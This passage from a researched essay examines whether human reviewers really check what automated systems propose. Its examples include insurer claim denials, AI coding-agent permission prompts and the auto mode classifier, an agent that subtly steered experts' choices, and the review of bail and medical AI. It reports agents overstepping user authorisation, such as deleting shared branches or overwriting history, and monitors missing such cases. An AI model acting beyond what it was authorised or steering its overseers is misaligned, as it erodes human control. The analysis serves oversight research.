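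The plaintiffs in a proposed class action in California argue that their health plans promised a review by a medical director that they did not get. One of them learned about PxDx only from ProPublica's article, according to the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). In that March 2025 ruling, Judge Dale Drozd dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits, because none of the plaintiffs had alleged enough facts, but he let them try again, as Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) notes. He let some plaintiffs proceed with claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty (the duty to act in plan members' interests). Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) attributes this to Cigna's own requirement that a human doctor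 evaluate the need for care.

By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and a similar case was under way in Connecticut. In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides in California asked the court for a little more time. The court had set the trial for 30 November 2027 and had not yet ruled on whether Cigna's reviews were lawful.

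California's legislature moved faster with its Physicians Make Decisions Act, which has been in force since January 2025 and forbids health insurers from letting software deny care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or other qualified professional has to decide, after considering the patient's medical history and circumstances. Cigna's medical directors were already physicians, so it is the duty to consider the individual patient that would rule out signing 50 denials at a time.

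## Do people who supervise AI agents check what they approve?

Software developers who work with AI agents approve commands one by one, unlike Cigna's doctors. But they can get dozens of requests in a long session, and each takes a keystroke to approve.

A *coding agent* is a language model with tools that let it act on a computer. If a developer asks it to find out why a login page is slow, it reads files, edits code and runs tests until it finishes, gets stuck or needs an answer. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's agent, Claude Code. Each user instruction led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes to more than 100.

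A *permission prompt* is a request to approve one of those actions. In manual mode, Claude Code stops before most actions that edit a file, run a command or connect to the network. The developer can approve the action, refuse it or tell Claude Code to stop asking about commands of that kind.

Judging an approval prompt can take some thought. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article from March 2026, describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete a group of them, but the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. To catch that, a reviewer has to work out what the command would do and compare it with what the user meant.

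### Prompts and plans

Anthropic's users approved 97% of permission prompts, and in August 2026 the company concluded from this that many were approving them by reflex. Its March article had put the rate at 93%. The users' settings are more informative than either rate because they show how many people had stopped reviewing certain commands altogether.

By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any program written in a language such as Python, and such a program can do almost anything, including delete files. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off. The 97% therefore covers only the commands that people were still asked about.

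Claude Code can also write a plan before it changes any code, and users rejected 39% of those plans. That makes it hard to attribute the 3% rejection rate for single commands to developers accepting whatever the agent proposes.

But the gap doesn't show that people review plans well. Users turn down a plan by choosing "No, keep planning", which is also how they ask for a change, so some of the 39% may be requests for small additions, such as another test. Plans also contain more choices to disagree with than commands do. If 39% of plans and 3% of commands needed changing, flawless reviewers would produce the same figures. Developers who ask for a plan first may also be more careful than those who don't.

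### One dangerous command

To measure how often people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Anthropic also tested the same commands on *auto mode*, in which a second AI model decides whether an action may go ahead.

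The testers rejected 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the automated check blocked 89%. Anthropic's counts are enough to fill in the overlap:

| | Tester rejected | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If a tester and the machine had both reviewed every command and either could stop it, they would have caught 943, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the machine alone. The testers stopped six of the 116 commands that the machine let through. They would have stopped about 16 if they had been as likely to catch the commands it missed as the ones it caught.

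The testers caught about 17% of planted commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's catch rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start.

There are other reasons for caution. Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if customers let it run for longer. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and a developer whose own database was at risk might read more carefully, although the testers may also have taken more care because they knew they were being evaluated. The August article also gives no false rejection rate for either side in this experiment, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's March tests partly address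 this, since an earlier version of the check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work.

Even so, 13.6% is worrying, because the planted commands were clearly dangerous and real mistakes are often subtler. A gap of 75 percentage points would also be hard to explain away. But the exact rate for working developers is much less certain, so it would be misleading to quote 13.6% as that rate.

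Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The model found a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and they may have used manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also depend on which sessions the systems flagged, so they aren't accident rates for ordinary use.

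### What changed when the check became the default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) noted that a newer version had made it the default more widely by late September. Anthropic's documentation now lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan, though organisations that use the settings for US health-privacy law still start in manual mode.

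Under auto mode, the user's own rules apply first. Reading files and editing code inside the project usually need no further approval. Most other actions go to the second model, which, according to the documentation, "reviews actions instead of you". In the design Anthropic described in March, this model received the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations couldn't lead it to a bad decision. If the second model blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, an interactive session goes back to asking the user for approval.

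For single actions, then, the developer has moved from in the loop to on the loop. She can still interrupt, but by default a command runs if another AI system allows it. Anthropic wrote the standard list of what that system should block, so the company now has some real authority too, as the people who wrote Uber's fraud rules did.

The developer still decides what to ask for and can insist on a plan. She can write standing rules that forbid an action or always require her approval. She can also set a limit in conversation, such as "don't push" (don't send the code to the shared repository), but unlike a written rule, that limit can disappear when the program shortens a long conversation to save space. She can review the finished work, and by default the check stops the agent from merging a change that no human has approved into shared code.

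The automated check is also not reliable enough to be the only safeguard for every action. In March it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user authorised. In the cases it missed, it usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised. For example, it took "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to shared code) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic admitted that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. It still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on.

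That advice is sensible, but most of the testers failed to do what it asks. Reserving review for a few important changes should help with fatigue. However, the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so showing fewer prompts won't be enough unless people read them.

### Do people control the plan and the final review?

Anthropic's analysis of 400,000 sessions suggests that people had already delegated most of the detail before the default changed. They made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, and about 20% of the decisions about how to do the work. If people really control the plan, losing the prompts may not matter much.

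A randomised trial gives some reason to doubt that people who supervise AI agents check what they approve. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in cause-and-effect analysis work with the AI agent Claude Code. The specialists had to estimate what an advice programme had achieved for farms in a fictional cooperative, and recommend expanding or ending it (KIberblick, *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, 2026). They faced four choices of method, each with two defensible options. For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it.

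The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. When explaining their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

Since both options were defensible, following the agent wasn't a mistake, and some participants may have found its case convincing. The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a much smaller effect, which was not statistically significant. KIberblick points out that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The main effect is still very large, and Anthropic, whose staff took part in the research, had no obvious commercial reason to want this result. A person can approve every step of a plan and remember doing so even if the agent supplied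 most of its content, so counting the plan as the person's decision may overstate their real authority.

Developers in one study varied in how closely they checked an agent's work at the final review. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. One said he read and approved every line. Others skimmed the changes, relied on passing tests or assumed that the agent had followed its plan. One developer had released a feature in a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He said he had reviewed every line and that they "looked legit". The researchers regard these habits as necessary adaptations to the volume of work rather than laziness.

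The volume of agent work to check has grown. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents at the company worked six times as many hours as employees did. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Anthropic is an extreme case, but most people will cut short a review that takes half their week.

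### Does supervising an agent make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues think the problem comes from how companies design agents and gets worse with use. In their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". A user has to do her own work while supervising an agent that produces plans, commands and explanations faster than she can follow them. She also practises the underlying skill less, so she gets worse at recognising mistakes.

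Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Companies train models partly on human ratings and may judge an agent partly by how often users object to it. A tired user tends to approve a confident summary that is easy to skim. If the company counts her approval as success, training will favour such summaries, which give the next user even less reason to look closely. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk and do not show that it has happened in a particular product. Much of their evidence about declining skills comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing.

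They consider the objection that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions the user is supposed to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for habits to catch up.

A harder objection to answer is that experienced users who have stopped reading approval prompts may be supervising more intelligently than people who click through all of them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic argues that effective oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters,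 which doesn't require approving every action.

The figures are evidence against the idea that experienced users stop paying attention. But a user who sees no approval prompts can stop the agent only by interrupting it, so some of the increase in interruptions may replace refusals she would have made at a prompt. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing context or corrections, and in 17% they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Nobody counted the errors that users failed to interrupt. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched their agents work, although they mostly gave the agents small tasks.

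Mitchell and colleagues don't insist on a prompt for every action either. They want automated checks for work that needs no judgement, so that people can save their attention for work that does. It is unclear whether people then use that attention to check plans and finished work. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode propose about 25% more code changes. These customers may already have been more productive, but if auto mode caused the increase, some of the attention it saved went into producing more work for somebody to review.

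## Why do reviewers approve without checking?

Even a rested, conscientious reviewer can approve wrong proposals, so carelessness alone may not explain low catch rates. She may have stopped expecting errors, or seen the machine's answer before forming her own. The mistake may not appear on her screen, or she may have reason to fear the consequences of saying no. These causes call for different remedies. For example, a clearer display does little for a reviewer whose employer will punish her for acting on what it shows.

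### People miss what they rarely find

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the first test of this in visual search, in which the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of displays containing a target from 50% to 1%. The share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%.

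*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) found that radiologists in a working hospital missed more cancers when cancer was rare. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal screening work of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that only about 1% of all cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in one session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in the clinic were found by all six.

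The radiologists knew that the second session was an experiment, so the two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. But Evans and colleagues point out that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found a change in how much evidence people needed before they reported a target, but no reliable change in their ability to tell a target from a harmless object.

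Dana could miss more errors in the same way. Suppose that her suspicion of each proposal follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 for sound proposals and 2 for wrong ones. If she rejects everything above 1, she catches about 25 of the week's 30 errors but also rejects about 154 sound proposals. If she raises her threshold to 1.5, she catches about 21 errors and rejects only about 65 sound proposals. That may be sensible if every mistake does equal harm, but not if a missed error does far more harm than a needless rejection.

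Attention may also matter. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls and regularly asked them whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when Ts were rare. If that is right, Dana's problem is partly boredom, and telling her how often the software errs won't fix that.

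The laboratory figures probably overstate the effect in an office. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when participants learned after every trial whether they had been right, feedback that reviewers seldom get. Smaller studies also reported larger effects, which suggests that journals may have favoured striking results. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, found a different pattern among 226 people who classified pictures of galaxies that an AI system had passed on to them. When most of the pictures belonged to one class, people became less accurate on that class, perhaps because they expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves.

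These experiments used pictures rather than machine proposals, but research on automation suggests the same. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people caught more of an automated system's failures when it was less reliable. Even then, they caught fewer than people doing the task by hand.

Adding reviewers may help less than an employer hopes, because rarity makes all of them more likely to miss a target. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found this effect in pooled judgements too. Pooling reduced misses in most conditions, but not where individuals already missed more than half of the rare targets.

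### The machine answers first

*Anchoring* is the influence of a first answer on later judgement. If Dana reads "refuse" before she opens the file, she may look for reasons to refuse and never ask what she would have decided herself.

Some deference is reasonable. Suppose the software is right about 99% of claims and Dana, working alone, is right about 90%. If their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on 10.8% of claims, and the software will be right in about 92% of those disagreements. A reviewer who knew this would often side with the software against her own view. But she can also use disagreements to find files that deserve a second look, and she loses that signal if the software's answer has already shaped hers.

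Pesenti and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Bondi and colleagues in which showing people a model's prediction anchored their judgement and affected their performance. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) compared two kinds of AI assistance for people who were reporting illegal online content and had to choose which legal provision it broke. One kind gave an answer with an explanation. The other, called "evaluative AI", laid out evidence for and against the options without recommending one. When the AI was wrong, people chose the correct provision 28 percentage points more often with evaluative AI.

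Anchoring may not explain all of this large difference, because the designs gave people different information as well as a different starting point. The Spanish trial of family doctors was inconclusive about the effect of seeing a suggestion. So the evidence that a machine's answer influences people is stronger than the evidence on how much of that influence comes from anchoring.

Reviewers also miss smaller errors more often than larger ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They detected 29% of the two-point errors, 41% of the three-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors.

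### Errors that never reach the screen

A reviewer can't catch an error that isn't visible in the material she checks. If only 40% of the software's mistakes show up in the summaries Dana reads, and she never opens the invoices, she can't catch more than 40% of the mistakes, however carefully she reads.

The AI's output can also steer a reviewer away from evidence in plain view. In the British mammography experiment, readers found fewer of the cancers that the AI had missed. Researchers also tracked eye movements, and Sánchez reports that the readers' gaze changed only when the prompts were wrong. Every image was complete, so the missing prompt seems to have affected where the readers looked.

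*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) reports that AI models given a narrow task omit safety-critical findings they would otherwise mention. It predicts that clinicians won't spot the missing findings themselves, but bases this on earlier research into automation bias rather than a test with clinicians.

Reviewers also need some sign of which answers to check. A colleague who is out of his depth may hesitate or contradict himself, but Lange (2025) points out in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that AI systems show no such self-doubt. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who saw ordinary AI answers did not verify the wrong ones significantly more often than the right ones. When the display showed how uncertain each answer was as a whole, people reported searching the internet for 51% of the wrong answers and 40% of the right ones. Marking uncertainty on small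 pieces of text made no significant difference.

### Who gets the blame?

A reviewer who spots a possible error still has to decide whether to act on it. If she wrongly overrules the machine, she made the mistake alone, whereas she can point to the machine's advice if she wrongly agrees with it.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested whether people judge the two cases differently. It asked 2,000 US adults to imagine a malpractice case about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or an unusual one, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how reasonable the doctor's decision was.

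In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to German adults and doctors. The doctors' judgments matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts rather than juries. Comparing cases in which the patient received the same dose separates the effect of overruling the AI from the effect of choosing an unusual treatment.

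| Group | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI overruled | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI overruled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

In all eight comparisons, people judged the doctor more harshly for overruling the AI. The penalty among US adults was 1.22 points in 2020 and 0.42 in 2023, whichever dose the patient received. In Germany, the difference was not statistically significant among the general public for the unusual dose or among doctors for the standard dose.

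Part of the penalty may come from hindsight, since the doctor who overruled the AI had rejected advice that now looked better than the treatment. Following standard care also gives doctors some protection. Tacconelli and colleagues found that when the AI recommended the unusual dose, people judged it about equally reasonable to accept or reject its advice.

Radiologists face a similar risk. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that participants in an experiment with more than 1,300 people blamed a radiologist more for missing an abnormality if AI had found it. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that mock jurors were more lenient when they knew the AI's error rate.

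The pattern may not extend to every profession. In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) ran two survey experiments about judges who receive algorithmic advice. Worries about over-reliance on that advice and punishment for departing from it prompted the study, which found no support for the hypothesis it tested. The medical experiments measured how outsiders assign blame, so they did not show that doctors approve bad advice because they fear blame.

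### When checking does not pay

Even without blame for overruling the machine, a reviewer may lose by checking. Suppose that the machine is wrong with probability *q* and that a reviewer who checks catches a share *k* of its errors. Each uncaught error costs the organisation *L*, and the reviewer bears a share *s* of that loss, perhaps through a smaller bonus or a reprimand. Checking costs her *c* in time and effort. The check saves her *qksL* on average, so she gains by checking only if

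*qksL* > *c*.

If 1% of cases contain an error, a check catches 80% of errors, and each missed error loses $1,000, a check saves the organisation an average of 0.01 × 0.8 × $1,000 = $8. A reviewer who bears 10% of the loss expects to save only $0.80 by checking. The check costs her $2, so she skips it, although the organisation would save four times that amount.

She would start checking if her share of the loss rose above 25% or the machine's error rate rose above 2.5%. So a more accurate machine can leave the organisation worse off. At an error rate of 3%, she checks, and the errors she misses cost the organisation an average of $6 per proposal. Her time brings the total to $8. If the error rate falls to 1%, she stops checking and the average cost rises to $10. This resembles the dip in Athey and colleagues' model.

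Blame for wrongly overruling the machine makes checking even less attractive. If the reviewer rejects 2% of correct proposals when she checks, and each such rejection costs her the equivalent of $20 in trouble with her manager, she loses another $0.40 per check on average, which halves her expected gain from checking.

The effort of checking also depends on the task. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that AI hints failed when people needed more effort to verify them than to reach their own first answer. A radiologist can inspect a marked spot quickly, but checking a long diagnosis may take nearly as much reasoning as making it.

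Few reviewers do this arithmetic, and many care about claimants or patients whether or not they would bear any of the loss from a mistake. Such concern works like a larger *s*. But a larger share of the loss might not solve the problem. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards helped people find rare targets, but how often a target appeared mattered more than the reward. The incentive condition explains why someone might skip a check, but not why the radiologists in the hospital experiment missed cancers in mammograms they had read.

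### Losing the skill to step in

Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* describes a problem that develops over years. Engineers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. In a passage quoted in *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision*, she divides the remaining tasks into monitoring the system and taking over from it.

Operators need practice to build the skill to take over from a computer. An operator who used to adjust a chemical process all day learned how it responded. Once a computer makes the adjustments, she gets little practice, but she still has to step in when something unusual happens that the computer can't handle. She therefore needs more training than before, even though her job seems easier.

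Extremely reliable systems also make monitoring worse. Their operators tend to lose focus and underestimate the chance of failure, according to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*. Reliability therefore leaves operators with less practice and makes them less likely to expect that they will need it.

### Did AI make endoscopists worse?

The most direct evidence of skill loss with modern AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel with a camera. Software can mark suspected growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced such software. They compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with those performed without AI in the three months after.

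Before, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%). Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The drop was 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

Nobody assigned endoscopists or patients at random, so the study can't establish that AI caused the drop. Sánchez notes that seasonal variation, a longer-term trend or a change in the mix of patients could also explain it. If doctors tended to use AI for higher-risk patients, for instance, the remaining patients would have had fewer adenomas to find. Three months is also too short to show a lasting loss.

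Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 procedures before they used AI software, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. Experienced endoscopists found a polyp (a growth in the bowel lining) of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before they used the software and 27.2% after it was removed. For inexperienced endoscopists, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software and was 36.3% after it was removed. Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last phases.

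Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using the software. A doctor used to waiting for a marker on the screen may search less actively at first without one, then get back into the habit of searching.

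The Norwegian trial has weaknesses too. The doctors estimated polyp size themselves. The inexperienced ones kept gaining experience over roughly two years, which could have hidden a loss of skill. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it.

Other findings are also somewhat reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline after the software was introduced, although growing experience could again have masked a loss. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared six endoscopists and found that those who had trained with the software later did better when working independently.

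The colonoscopy studies make skill loss plausible but don't establish that it is common or lasting. They are also a mild test of Bainbridge's argument, because an endoscopist still steers the camera and searches the bowel while the software runs. Dana only reads the software's conclusions, and a new colleague who joined after its introduction might never have decided a claim from scratch.

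## Is human control worth keeping where the machine decides better?

Suppose Dana has plenty of time, knows the work and loses nothing by overruling the software. The insurer could still end up with more wrong decisions than it would without her, because she will sometimes overrule the software when it is right. If the software makes fewer mistakes than she does, deferring to it looks reasonable rather than lazy.

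Lange sets out the philosophical version of this objection, the track-record argument. If an authority is reliably right more often than you are, you do best to adopt its answers and set your own reasons aside. Even weighing your own view against the authority's risks making you less accurate. Taken to its conclusion, the argument implies that the insurer should remove Dana's "reject" button.

### When review adds more errors than it removes

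Let *q* be the machine's error rate, *k* the reviewer's catch rate and *f* her false rejection rate. As a share of all decisions, she removes *qk* errors and adds (1 − *q*)*f* new ones. Review therefore reduces errors only if

*qk* > (1 − *q*)*f*.

Suppose the machine is wrong in 20 of 1,000 cases. A reviewer catches 10 of these errors but also overturns 30 correct decisions. Ten of the machine's errors remain and she has added 30, so the total rises from 20 to 40. Since she catches half of the machine's errors, she would reduce the total only if she overturned fewer than about 1% of its correct decisions, but she overturned about 3%.

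A reviewer reduces errors only if more than half of the decisions she overturns are wrong. Of the three reviewers who each approved 97% of Dana's proposals, the one who caught half the errors rejected 15 wrong proposals and 15 right ones, so the insurer ended up with 30 errors, as many as with no review.

The condition gets harder to meet as the machine improves.

| Machine's error rate | Highest false rejection rate at which review still helps, with a 50% catch rate |
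|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5% |
| 5% | 2.6% |
| 2% | 1.0% |
| 0.2% | 0.1% |

This arithmetic treats all errors as equally bad. If each error she catches would have done ten times as much harm as each one she adds, the 1% limit rises to about 10%. It also treats a rejection as final. If a rejected case only gets a second look, a false rejection may cause no more than a delay.

Human reviewers can add more errors than they remove, even when they catch most of a machine's mistakes. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 801 untrained people judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Many of the pairs were false matches by commercial face recognition algorithms. Stricter settings produce fewer false matches, but the remaining ones look more alike. People missed 8.5% of the false matches from the most lenient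 range of settings and 21% of those from the strictest. They also rejected 33% of the true matches. At those rates, review would reduce errors only if more than about 27% to 29% of the algorithm's matches were wrong.

Results might be better at a real checkpoint, because the researchers had picked difficult pairs, and three-quarters of the pairs showed different people, which may have made participants too ready to say "different". A false match that leads to a wrongful arrest is also much worse than a true match that somebody has to recheck.

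The same condition applies to AI reviewers. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a language model that reviewed its own answers rejected 35% of the correct ones. This did little damage because the model usually gave the same correct answer when asked to revise it. If it had changed its answer after every false rejection, it would have been less accurate than with no review.

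### Managers and judges who overruled the software

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms filling low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants took an online test that rated them green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they preferred. Half the workers left within about 99 days, so the firms cared a lot about how long people stayed. Managers who more often passed over better-rated applicants hired people who left sooner. A one-standard-deviation increase in how often managers did this was associated with 6% to 7% shorter employment.

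Firms sometimes hired the passed-over applicants in a later month. Green applicants who had been passed over for a red one stayed about 14% longer than the reds. Where firms measured output per hour, exceptions were not associated with higher productivity, as they might have been if managers were choosing more talented workers who would leave sooner. This wasn't an experiment, however, and the data did not include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have been cases in which green applicants turned the job down.

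When bail judges in a large American city overrode an algorithm's recommendations, they raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The algorithm predicts which defendants will miss a court date or be arrested again if released before trial. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because a lenient judge will see more misconduct simply by releasing more people. They found that 90% of the judges did worse when overriding the algorithm than it would have done, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden it at random.

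The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They seem to have made good use of information it lacked, and in a survey they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances. The weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. They were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after a case in which another defendant was arrested for a violent offence while on release.

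*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The result depended on whether the people or the AI did better alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. When the same researchers used pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people reached 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the machine. If so, human review works worst where the machine is much better than the reviewer.

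### What newer research changes

More capable AI has not removed this pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though that analysis was exploratory.

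In some recent results, though, people and AI together did better than AI alone. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered just over a third of questions correctly on their own, and the best AI on each team answered about three-quarters correctly. Together they got 81.7% right. Only 7.7% of final answers differed from both AI answers, so people helped mainly by choosing well between them.

The most direct challenge comes from another bail study, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025). It analysed interim data on 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a coin flip decided whether the judge saw a risk score. Seeing the score did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. Following the score in every case would have led to more unnecessary cash bail without significantly reducing new offences by people released without cash bail.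 The language model Llama 3 was also harsher than the judge, but it dates from 2024 and is a poor guide to what current models would do.

The two bail studies conflict less than they seem to. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested how well the algorithm ranked defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the actual recommendations, including how harsh they were. An algorithm can rank people well and still recommend bail too often. In that case, the county could make the algorithm recommend bail less often instead of relying on judges to correct its recommendations one at a time.

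Human reviewers help most when they have information to add. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, found that loan officers contributed more to profits when decisions involved "soft" information, and less when the officers' interests conflicted with the lender's. According to *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), such information can mislead people when they treat the AI's advice as independent of what they already know. If a reviewer distrusts a claim because it arrived late, and the software advises refusal for the same reason, the reviewer may count the delay twice.

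People also need to override the machine in the right cases. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to step in when recommendations were least accurate. A limit on overrides may help. In *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 553 workers who stocked vending machines in China. Workers who could freely reduce the AI's orders cut inventory by 1.95%, but sales fell by 1.19%. Those limited to two reductions per machine cut inventory by 1.28% without losing sales, because they chose better products to reduce.

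Lange himself rejects complete deference. He thinks people should defer to a proven AI system by default, except when a question lies outside the area in which it has proved reliable, when it shows bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or when the user has relevant information it probably didn't consider. The last exception fits the best bail judges, but the other judges may have thought it applied to them too.

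Where the machine decides better, routine human sign-off is often hard to justify on accuracy alone. The case for human control then has to rest on something other than accuracy, or on errors that don't show up in average accuracy.

### Rare errors that happen together

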